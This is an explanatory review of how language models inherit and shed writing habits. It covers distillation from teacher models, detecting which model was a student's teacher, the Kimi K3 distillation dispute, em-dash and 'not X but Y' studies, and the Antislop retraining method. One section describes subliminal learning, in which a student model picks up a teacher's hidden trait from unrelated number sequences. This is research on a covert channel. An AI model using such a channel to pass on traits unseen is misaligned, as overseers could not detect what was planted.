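*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress raters but gained little of its knowledge.

Newer work suggests that students can also gain ability from a teacher, at least in a narrow field. When the second teacher in Jang and colleagues' experiment was stronger than the first, the students' median accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points on two mathematics tests. When it was weaker, accuracy fell by 10.5 points on one test and 13.6 on the other. These findings are compatible with the 2023 result, which concerned broad knowledge that a few thousand answers can hardly contain.

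In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) could identify the teacher of a small Qwen model after the model had trained on just 32 answers. Their method uses the probability of whole answers, so it detects content as well as style. But 32 answers are too few to teach much mathematics, so the student probably learns style first.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

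A student can even acquire a trait that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher to love cats and have it continue a sequence of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a student on the teacher's numbers and ask for its favorite animal. Sometimes the student picks cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of such a reply.

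Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model. They attribute this to the two models starting from the same internal numbers, so that training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs pulls its numbers toward the teacher's, which can bring other traits along. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes later work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

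Sharing a base model now looks like a strong advantage but not a strict requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number sequences. They counted how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's favored animal than every comparison student was. In the Pythia family, this happened in 97 percent of runs with the same base model, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19 percent of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 percentage points.

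Subliminal learning can occur with or without LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Tang and colleagues produced it by training a whole model, although the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA.

None of these experiments tested writing style. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colors. Ordinary distillation can pass on style without a hidden channel, because the teacher's phrasing is in the text. The hidden channel would matter to a developer who removes an idiom from the examples and expects it to disappear from the student. A company that reuses its own rollouts, as OpenAI did in the goblin case, may well have a teacher and student with the same base model. Paraphrasing the examples might be safer than deleting the idiom, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026)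 cites work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. But if another model does the paraphrasing, it may add its own habits.

In another form of distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears this way, even though they had screened the text for bears. When they also left animal names out of the probabilities, the effect shrank drastically but did not disappear. A writing habit could presumably spread in the same way. If the teacher gives "delve" a high probability at many points, the student can learn to use the word even if it never appears in the training text, so a text filter would have nothing to remove.

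### AI-written pages as an unplanned teacher

A model can also learn from an earlier one through the web. Pew Research Center estimates that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI writing. This estimate covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10 to 15 percent of the archive and are not a random sample of it. Dolezal and colleagues used a different archive and estimated almost the same share, 35 percent of newly published websites.

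Different writing habits spread across the web at different times. A group of words including "delve", "tapestry" and "underscore" reached 21 uses per 10,000 words in the second half of 2023 and has since risen only to 26. Em dashes stayed at around 5 per 10,000 words until the end of 2024, then rose to 11 by the first half of 2026. "It's not just X, it's Y" and similar constructions rose from 0.9 to 2.4 over the whole period, although the earliest figures are probably based on few pages. A new base model trained on all of this text would be exposed to the habits of several generations of models at once.

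It is less clear whether training on these AI-written pages changes how a finished model writes. Pew counted the pages but did not train a model on them. The most relevant evidence so far is Juzek and Ward's finding that the base version of Llama 3.1 was slightly familiar with ChatGPT's prose, which could be due to chance. A proper test would train one base model on a collection that includes the AI-written pages and another on the same collection with human-written pages in their place. Both models would then get the same post-training, and researchers would count the idioms in their output. Much also depends on which sites developers keep when they filter their data, since about 10 percent of .com pages showed signs of AI writing in early 2026, compared with about 1 percent of .edu pages.

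Web text makes it harder to infer distillation from style. If two models share an odd phrase, one may have trained on the other's answers, or both may have learned it from the same web pages.

### Does Kimi sound like Claude because of distillation?

This problem affects the most public dispute about inherited style. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some people concluded, partly from its writing, that Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude.

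The companies and governments involved contradict each other about whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. According to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of extracting 3.4 million outputs from Anthropic's models for distillation. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build K3 (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence.

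Li Yutong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to a new architecture. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports another employee's joke that Moonshot must have set a world record, because K3 came out only two weeks after Fable.

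The joke is a reasonable answer to the claim about Fable, but not to Anthropic's accusation in February, which was about earlier Claude models. Huang's denial is mostly about where K3's abilities come from. A model could get its abilities from its developer's own engineering and still get much of its style from the answers of another company's model. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, 200 answers were enough to replace one signature with another, although the student models were tiny compared with K3.

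The claim that K3 sounds like Claude rests largely on readers' impressions. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (2026), the blogger cmart describes Claude's voice as "short punchy sentences and eyeball kicks" and hears it in K3 too. cmart assumes that K3 was distilled from Claude and doesn't measure how often these features appear. cmart also suggests that people who read a lot of Claude's output may be picking up the style themselves, in which case K3 could also have learned it from their writing.

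Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude. This is more specific than a general resemblance in tone, but a model can also learn the name from conversations with Claude on the web.

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tests whether models do more than repeat Claude's name. The researchers gave seven Chinese and Western models different names and measured how their behavior changed. They report that GLM 5.2, from another Chinese developer, has a Claude character, including Claude's stylistic markers, that the name can bring out. This character is harder to explain by a few stray mentions of the name, but the finding doesn't show whether GLM learned it from purchased answers or from web pages.

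Shared web text has not made all models sound the same. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that could tell answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart with 97.1 percent accuracy. Running answers from K3 and other new models through a similar classifier would show whether it mistakes K3's answers for Claude's more often than it does the others'. This would measure the resemblance but not identify its cause.

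Jang and colleagues prove a limit on any such test. Suppose that two training histories are equally likely, for example one with direct distillation and one with only web text. The best possible accuracy at telling them apart from the model's answers is

(1 + d) / 2

where d is 0 if the two histories lead to identical answers and 1 if the answers never overlap. If d is 0.2, even a perfect test is right only 60 percent of the time.

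A student's teacher is harder to identify when the candidates include related models. The researchers' method correctly named DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven public models, but when they added other models distilled from R1 to the candidates, it was right for only one of the seven. Chains in which one model's student becomes another's teacher are common. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). If K2.5 did have some of Claude's habits, Inkling could have inherited them even if Thinking Machines never used Claude.

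An earlier version of the student helps a great deal. Rawat and colleagues compare how well the student and an earlier version predict a candidate teacher's answers:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a high score means the student has become better at predicting that teacher's text. In controlled experiments, the score identified the right teacher almost every time. With the undistilled version for comparison, it was still right for six of the seven R1 models after Jang and colleagues added the related candidates. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the score identified R1 as the teacher, which came out between QwQ-32B's preview and final versions. Rawat and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the candidate teachers may have trained on one another's text.

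Moonshot releases Kimi's weights, so outsiders could run this comparison on K3 and Claude. Choosing the earlier version would be difficult. K2.5 is the obvious candidate, but if it had already trained on Claude's answers, the comparison would miss that part of the influence. When Jang and colleagues used an already distilled model as the earlier version, the method identified R1 in only 3 of 12 cases. An older Kimi model would avoid this problem, but more AI-written text would have appeared on the web between the two versions. Limited access to Claude's reasoning is another obstacle. The method failed entirely on models distilled from R1 when it had only R1's final answers, and companies with closed models often show users only final answers or a summary of the reasoning.

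## The em dash and "not X but Y": what happens when a model is told to stop

Most people who use a language model can't change its training data or its rewards, so when one of its habits annoys them, the obvious remedy is to ask it to stop. For a long time this worked badly with the em dash. Users shared prompts that had failed on OpenAI's forum, and Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT kept using the mark even when a user's saved instructions told it not to.

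### Twelve models and three instructions

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured how well such requests work. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek wrote 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. They wrote one set with no further instruction. For a second set, the prompt also asked for flowing prose without markdown such as headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. Freeburg then counted the em dashes and markdown in the essays, which came to about 240,000 words.

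Freeburg's human baseline was eight published essays totaling 57,232 words. They averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. When given only the topic, eight of the twelve models exceeded the human average. GPT-4.1 had the highest rate, 10.62, which is well within the human range. The two Llama models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words, and Freeburg checked that they weren't using double hyphens or shorter dashes instead.

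The second instruction removed nearly all markdown from every model's essays. Although it doesn't mention dashes, the number of em dashes per 1,000 words also fell from 9.09 to 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.53 to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-4.1, it fell only from 10.62 to 9.10.

Freeburg then tested four models again and added a third instruction, which kept the ban on markdown and also told the model not to use em dashes:

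| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown, no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0 | 0 |

Even under a direct ban, GPT-4.1 used the em dash more often than the average human essayist. The ban cut its rate by two-thirds, but a user who still found a dash in almost every essay would conclude that the model had ignored the request. If dashes fell at random, the chance that a 1,000-word essay had none would be e^(−rate), where the rate is the number of dashes per 1,000 words. That chance is about 2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 21 percent for DeepSeek V3. Real dashes probably cluster, so somewhat more essays would have none.

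GPT-4.1 broke the ban on em dashes more often in longer texts. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words on each of three topics, the model used about 65 dashes in 9,331 words, or 6.97 per 1,000. Claude Opus 4.6 again used none.

These are small samples, collected by one independent researcher. Most of the rates in the first test are based on ten essays, and those for Gemini 2.5 Pro on three. The differences between the two tests give a rough idea of the noise. When the prompt gave only a topic, GPT-5.4 scored 1.43 in the first test and 0.75 in the second, while DeepSeek V3 scored 6.95 and 8.66. The drops for GPT-4.1 and Claude under a direct ban are much larger than these differences. Freeburg also sent the requests without a system prompt, so the figures may not match what people see in the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

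### Markdown, old books or popular taste

Freeburg attributes the em dash habit to "markdown leaking into prose". Much of the well-organized text on the web, for example on GitHub and Stack Overflow, is in markdown, where hyphens mark list items and rows of hyphens mark breaks between sections. According to this theory, models learn from such text to mark boundaries with dashes. The em dash has no function in markdown, but it is the only one of these dash-like marks that is also normal punctuation, so models keep using it when they are told not to use formatting. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

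Freeburg's first test offers some support for this. Models that used more markdown also tended to use more em dashes, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, where 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 is a large exception, with the second-highest dash rate but less than one piece of markdown per 1,000 words.

The survival of the dash is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model told to avoid headers and lists would keep using dashes wherever the habit came from. In several models, the dash did not survive. The near-disappearance of Claude's dashes might mean that dashes and markdown are linked inside the model, but the request for "flowing prose" might have discouraged dashes by itself. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test, since it attributes a high rate of dashes to post-training that amplified the tendency and a low rate to post-training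 that suppressed it. A fairer test would need models trained on very little markdown.

The only base model in the study is Llama 3.1 8B. It produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the post-trained version produced none. Freeburg treats the four dashes as evidence of a latent tendency, but 0.49 is far below the human average, and any model trained on human prose should produce an occasional dash. The theory also requires post-training to raise the rate in models such as GPT-4.1, whereas post-training lowered it in the Llama family. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models that would allow the right comparison.

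A rival theory is that models picked up the em dash from old books. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, points out that GPT-3.5 hardly used the mark, while GPT-4o used it about ten times as often. Between the two releases, AI companies began scanning printed books to get more text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024. Goedecke suspects that OpenAI did something similar, and that the scanned books were older than the pirated ones it had probably used before. Dash use in English peaked around 1860 at about 0.35 percent of the word count, compared with 0.25 to 0.275 percent in recent decades.

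The dates fit the theory that the dashes come from scanned old books, but the size of the effect doesn't. A rate of 0.35 percent is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 uses three times as many. Some novels do reach that level. *The Em Dash*, an episode of the design podcast *99% Invisible* from 2025 or later, counts one dash for every 90 words of *Jane Eyre*, or about 11 per 1,000. But a model would have to copy the punctuation of such novels and almost nothing else, and Goedecke wonders why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculation, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when, or whether, the company scanned old books.

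In an interview for *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist at Florida International University, says that engineers give celebrated authors and journalists more weight in training, and that these writers use the dash constantly. He gives no figures for either claim.

The third possible explanation is that raters prefer em dashes because they look polished or make prose sound conversational. Freeburg objects that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist under a formatting ban the way em dashes do, but the study counted only em dashes and markdown, so it can't support that comparison. The raters' dialect is an unlikely cause, since Goedecke found that em dashes made up 0.022 percent of the word count in a collection of Nigerian English, less than a tenth of the usual English rate.

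The comedian Theo Von asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about ChatGPT's em dashes in a podcast interview that Fortune (2025) covered that July. In the clip that 99% Invisible plays, Altman mentions a team that decides on the model's personality, then says that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". He adds that there are now too many and that OpenAI should fix it.

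Altman made this remark offhand, and the podcast's reporter doubts that it is the whole story. He was talking about users, so the remark doesn't show that hired raters favored the dash, and he doesn't explain how OpenAI added more. But it is the only direct account of the cause from someone positioned to know, and it describes a deliberate response to people's preferences. It also fits the later decline, since GPT-5.4 used about a seventh as many dashes as GPT-4.1 in Freeburg's first test without being told to use fewer. Markdown or old books could still explain why the model used em dashes before OpenAI added more.

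Altman's account doesn't cover Claude or DeepSeek. Their developers may have found the same preference among their own users or raters. Goedecke thinks today's models have also picked up some of the habit from other models' text, but doubts this explains much of the habit in Chinese models.

### A study that found too few em dashes

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (May 2026) seems to contradict all of this. The 13 models in the study used em dashes at an average of only 18.4 percent of the human baseline.

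A good part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Ten of the 13 are open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and five of those are base models. Four belong to the Llama family, which hardly uses the em dash. Of the five heaviest users in Freeburg's test, only Claude 3.5 Haiku is included. The models behind the average also varied widely. GPT-4o mini reached 129 percent of the baseline, so the other twelve must have averaged about 9 percent.

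The baselines differ too. For most models, the May study used a sample of The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models that includes code and forum posts. Em dashes occur there roughly 0.4 times per 1,000 words (0.038 percent), about an eighth of the rate in Freeburg's essays. The choice of baseline can therefore change whether a model appears to overuse them. GPT-5.4's rate of 1.43 per 1,000 words is less than half of the essayists' average but nearly four times the rate in The Pile.

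However, a lower baseline should make models look like heavier users, so it can't explain why the May study found the opposite. Freeburg measured 4.16 dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4o mini, which also happens to be 129 percent of the essayists' average but would be about 1,100 percent of The Pile's rate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Freeburg's figure would be almost 2,000 percent of The Pile's rate, while the May study puts it at 129 percent at most.

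The essays in the May study were analyses of public issues such as remote work and climate change. The difference in essay type could explain some of this gap, but hardly a factor of eight or more. The study describes its counts as a percentage of tokens in one place and as a rate per 1,000 words or per 1,000 tokens in others, so it may contain a unit conversion error. Until someone repeats the count, Freeburg's rates seem more believable for commercial models, because they fit users' complaints and Altman's view that ChatGPT used too many em dashes.

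### When "not X but Y" is justified

A model told not to use em dashes can still write sentences in the pattern "it's not X, it's Y". Goedecke notes that many of the dashes appear in this pattern, where a comma would work just as well.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) connects the "not X but Y" pattern with epanorthosis, a figure of classical rhetoric in which a speaker returns to something just said to strengthen it, soften it or take it back. Cicero used it against the conspirator Catiline when he told the Senate that Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself to say that he was even attending the Senate. The correction adds a more alarming fact. The correction in "He was running, or rather, walking briskly" is also justified, because it changes what the listener believes.

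The empty version of "not X but Y" denies a belief that nobody held. "We do not sell products. We build experiences" corrects no one, and the company does sell products. Boggia rewrites a similar line, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change", to say that the speaker works as a consultant with a focus on organizational change. The rewrite keeps all the information in the original and adds more.

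How often people use the pattern depends heavily on the kind of text. Boggia had three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) write short texts in several genres, and used a program to count "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y" in these and in human texts:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Human | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
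| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Promotional text | no data | 26.4 |

Only the differences for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven tests. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and others from long before the models' time, so some of the gap may be due to the period. In the speeches, the smallest Claude model used the figure at the human rate, and the two larger ones used it at rates of 37 and 46. Boggia concludes that the models overuse the figure in persuasive writing and underuse it in casual writing.

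That conclusion depends on a counting program whose English version nobody has checked. Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand on 206 short passages. Of the cases it flagged, 82 percent were real corrections in text by models but only 17 percent were in human text, because people mostly use "not" and "but" for ordinary contrasts. If the English version made similar errors, the real rates for speeches would be about 2.5 for people and 27 for Claude, an elevenfold difference instead of a twofold one. The rates for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, so the underuse there would almost vanish. This correction is rough because it doesn't account for cases the program misses, but it suggests that the table understates the overuse.

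### Five attempts to reduce the pattern

Boggia tried to reduce the pattern in Italian, in speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays:

| Method | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 43 | 15 |
| Keeping the best of six answers | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished text | 59.9 | 0 |
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

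The starting rates differ because the tests used different models or prompts, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

The three Claude models were instructed to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern, with a few typical forms listed. The figures in the first row are averages over the three genres. Use of the pattern fell by 72 percent in speeches and 70 percent in argumentative essays. The 48 percent fall in promotional text could easily be due to chance. As with the em dash, the effect varied greatly by model. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the counted forms altogether, while Haiku still used them about half as often as before.

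Choosing among six answers and rewriting the text both need extra computation for every answer, but neither requires training. To choose among the six, Boggia kept the answer in which the program had counted the fewest uses, then measured success with the same kind of count, so some improvement was guaranteed.

The last two methods train a small add-on to an open model. DPO taught the add-on to tell emphatic sentences from plain ones, but the model's own writing contained slightly more of the pattern afterwards. SFT on the plain answers alone nearly eliminated it. The SFT run also used more examples and a larger add-on, so this doesn't prove that SFT is better for style. DPO can change a style, as Geng and colleagues' runaway headings showed.

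Boggia thinks the aim should be the human rate for each genre, since a model that never corrects a misunderstanding writes worse. The add-on could help reach that rate because its strength is adjustable. At three-quarters strength, argumentative essays had 12.3 uses per 10,000 words, close to a human rate of about 12. At one-quarter strength, though, the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 before falling at higher settings. Each of these figures comes from only twelve texts. The human target is also uncertain because it comes from a single author, the 18th-century Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, and the program probably counts many of his ordinary contrasts as corrections.

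Boggia did not measure whether the texts kept their meaning or remained pleasant to read. Ocal suspects that forbidding the em dash can make prose a little flatter, because it pushes the model away from its most probable phrasings. Freeburg did not test for this flattening either.

### Why a pattern is harder to ban than a character

An em dash is a single character, so people agree on whether a text contains one, and a program can count them without error. If a model keeps using em dashes after being told to stop, the user can search for them and replace them, though this is tedious.

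"Not X but Y" has no fixed form. It can also appear as "X? No. Y", as "X, or rather, Y" or as two separate sentences, and a model can use wordings that no list includes, such as "less a product than an experience". Boggia's instruction and counting program covered largely the same few forms, so a model that switched to other wordings would have seemed to improve more than it did. This may partly explain the fall to zero in Sonnet and Opus.

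Banning "not" and "but" would do too much damage, since they are among the most useful words in the language. For the same reason, it is hard to block the pattern while the model is generating text. Any rule based on wording would catch many ordinary sentences. If only 17 percent of the flagged cases in human prose are real corrections, the program flags about five ordinary contrasts for each real correction.

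Whether a use is empty depends on its function, and people disagree about that too. The two annotators who checked Boggia's program made the same decision on 66 percent of the candidates, a kappa of 0.35 after correcting for chance. A model told to avoid only the empty uses has to make a judgment on which two human readers often disagreed.

### What stays the same after the instruction

An instruction about em dashes, like the goblin ban in Codex, does not change the model itself. In a new conversation without the instruction, the model uses em dashes at its old rate again. Custom instructions in ChatGPT only save the user from repeating the request, because the software adds them to the start of every conversation.

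In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT finally obeyed custom instructions not to use em dashes. OpenAI confirmed this, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*, but said users had to ask for it explicitly. OpenAI had made the model better at following the request but had not changed its default. In June 2026, Ocal still thought the default had changed little, but GPT-5.4's low rate of em dashes in Freeburg's essays suggests that OpenAI had by then reduced the default rate in at least one model.

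The default also matters for later models. If a developer uses GPT-4.1 to write training examples and doesn't mention dashes, the examples will probably contain them at GPT-4.1's usual rate, even if many users ban dashes in their own conversations. Telling GPT-4.1 to avoid dashes could help, because a new model trained on examples with fewer dashes might use fewer without being asked. But the developer would need more than an instruction to remove them all, since GPT-4.1 still used almost four per 1,000 words when directly told not to use any.

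## Retraining a model to drop overused phrases

Retraining changes the model itself, so users don't have to ask it to avoid a habit, and any training examples it writes for a later model should show less of that habit. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built programs that find the phrases a model overuses, stop it from writing them, and turn the corrections into training data. After retraining, Google's Gemma 3 12B used those phrases 83 to 92 percent less often.

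### Finding the phrases

The researchers had each model write 2,000 texts from creative writing prompts posted on Reddit. They calculated how many times as often each word appeared in the model's writing as in human writing, and did the same for two- and three-word sequences after removing very common words, so "voice barely above a whisper" counts as "voice barely whisper". Gemma used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often.

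Some of the ratios for single words reflect the genre. The human word frequencies come from wordfreq, a database of general language, and fiction uses "nodded", "muttered" and "whispered" more than general language does. All three were among the 120 most overused words for most of the 67 models the researchers profiled. The comparison is better for word sequences, because the researchers compared those with Reddit stories and old books. "Voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word sequences for 69 percent of the models.

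Models from the same family had similar lists, but the lists differed between families, so the program makes a new one for each model. A 2,000-item list for Gemma had room for 1,000 words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences.

### Backing up and choosing again

The simplest way to ban a word is to block its first token, but other words may start with the same token. If "catatonic" starts with the token "cat", blocking that token also removes every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler waits until the model has written a complete banned phrase. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. The new probability is

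p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 (none) to 1 (practically total). A rule called min-p then discards every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most probable token's, which keeps the sampler from choosing nonsense.

In this example, the probabilities are invented and every name is a single token. A story has reached the word "Princess", and the model gives "Elara" a probability of 70 percent, "Nadia" 10, "Freya" 8 and "Isolde" 6. Many other names share the remaining 6 percent, each with less than 1 percent. If s is 0.2, the sampler divides Elara's probability by 100, which leaves 0.7 percent. Nadia is now the most likely name, so if the min-p fraction is 0.1, a name needs at least a tenth of Nadia's probability, or 1 percent. Elara and the rare names drop out, and the sampler picks Nadia, Freya or Isolde.

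With the same settings, the model still writes a banned word if no other word fits. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model begins with "The art of". "Tapestry" has a probability of 99 percent, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.05 percent. After the division by 100, "tapestry" is still about 20 times as probable as "mural", so min-p discards "mural" and the model writes "tapestry".

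The sampler can also ban sentence patterns written as search expressions. It reduced the count of "not X, but Y" to zero in a small Qwen model, but the researchers, much like Boggia, counted only the wordings they had banned.

The sampler does not change the model, and its backing up slowed writing by 69 percent with 1,000 banned items and by 96 percent with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also used the sampler to produce training data.

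### Training on a single token

Each time the sampler backs up, it records a training example containing the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase, and the alternatives that passed min-p. The token that began the phrase is labeled as rejected, and the alternatives are labeled as chosen. The ban list determines what the model should avoid, so no rater is involved.

The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), works only on the point where the banned phrase began. At every point in a text, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e^logit. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as probable. FTPO tries to make the logit y_c of each chosen token exceed the rejected token's logit y_r by a margin m, which is 2 by default. Each chosen token adds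 a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

w × log(1 + e^(m − (y_c − y_r)))

The weight w is 1 while the chosen token is behind. It falls to 0 as the token's lead grows to m, after which the example no longer trains the model to favor that token.

Two penalties limit side effects. One applies to any change in the logits of tokens that are neither chosen nor rejected. The other applies to the chosen and rejected tokens, but only once their logits have moved by more than a set amount.

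In the invented example, Isolde's logit starts about 2.5 below Elara's. Suppose that training lowers Elara's logit by 3.5 and raises those of the three alternatives by 1 each. All three then lead Elara by more than 2, and the push stops. The probabilities, in percent, are now:

| Name | Original model | With the sampler | After FTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 70 | 0 | 3 |
| Nadia | 10 | 42 | 37 |
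| Freya | 8 | 33 | 30 |
| Isolde | 6 | 25 | 22 |
| All other names | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so the share of the other names rises from 6 to 8 percent even though their logits have not changed. A penalty on changes in probability would push that share back down. FTPO penalizes changes in the logits instead, so it does not penalize this rise.

DPO can train on the same examples, but it compares the rejected token with only one alternative at a time and doesn't stop once the gap between them reaches a set margin. Both tokens can become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. DPO's one main control, β, limits both wanted and unwanted changes.

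Paech and colleagues tested FTPO's safeguards by removing them. When they effectively removed the margin, Gemma began repeating single words, and its writing score fell from 68 to 20 out of 100. When they removed the penalty on chosen and rejected tokens, even the chosen tokens' logits fell by 2.9 on average, and the writing score dropped to 40.

### Suppression and its costs

The main comparison used Gemma 3 12B. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, both scored in percent. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model's score set to 100.

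| Training and size of ban list | Reduction in banned items (percent) | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 88.8 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9 | 87.6 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5 | 88.0 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 88.9 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 84.7 |
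| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1 | 86.4 |

At full strength, the sampler removed every banned item, and writing quality was slightly higher than the original model's. Blocking first tokens ruined the text, and the quality score was 28 with the longest list. The researchers report MMLU and GSM8K scores only for the trained models.

Training Gemma with FTPO on a list of 2,000 banned items lowered its scores by about 3 points on MMLU and 4 on long stories. Training with the longest list lowered neither score, so some of the differences may be noise.

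DPO loses much less quality when β is set higher than the 0.1 used in the table. In a separate test with 1,000 banned items, DPO with β at 1 lost less than 1 percent of its quality score, but it removed only 74.7 percent of the banned items, compared with 94.4 percent for FTPO.

In Mistral Small, FTPO removed 89 percent of 1,000 banned items and raised the quality score from 72.9 to 74.6. In Llama 3.3 70B, it removed only 66 percent. That model tended to become repetitive during training, so the researchers trained only its output layer.

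AI judges gave all the writing scores. GPT-5 rated quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated long stories. GPT-5's instructions covered spelling, formatting, consistency, coherence and repetition as well as overall quality, so its score is better for detecting a broken model than for detecting dull prose. Paech and colleagues leave tests with human readers and other kinds of writing to future work.

Liquid AI adapted the method for an early version of a small model that sometimes got stuck repeating itself. On hard mathematics and coding problems, the share of answers with such loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent.

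### New favorites in place of old ones

When a model stops using "Elara", the probability moves to other names, and one of them may become overused in turn. Antislop's program can run again with the bans in place and add any newly overused phrases to the list. However, the published settings for the 2,000-item list add no items in later rounds.

Paech and colleagues offer some evidence that retraining doesn't just replace one large set of overused phrases with another. They made a new list of overused words and phrases for a retrained Gemma and compared it with the lists for other models and for human authors. The retrained model's list was closer to the human authors' than any other model's was. A few newly overused phrases could still have appeared without changing this result.

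An outside test found some. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* includes a larger Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, that had gone through FTPO. The study measures the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

sum of c × (c − 1) over all names, divided by N × (N − 1)

where c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. FTPO reduced this chance from 9.1 to 4.4 percent. "Elara", the second most common name in the original model's roughly 200 stories, dropped out of the top three, and "Flora" entered it. "Tiber" remained the most common name, with 47 characters compared with 68 before. Each story had to include five given picture symbols, and "Tiber" may simply have been too rare in the Reddit stories to get on the ban list.

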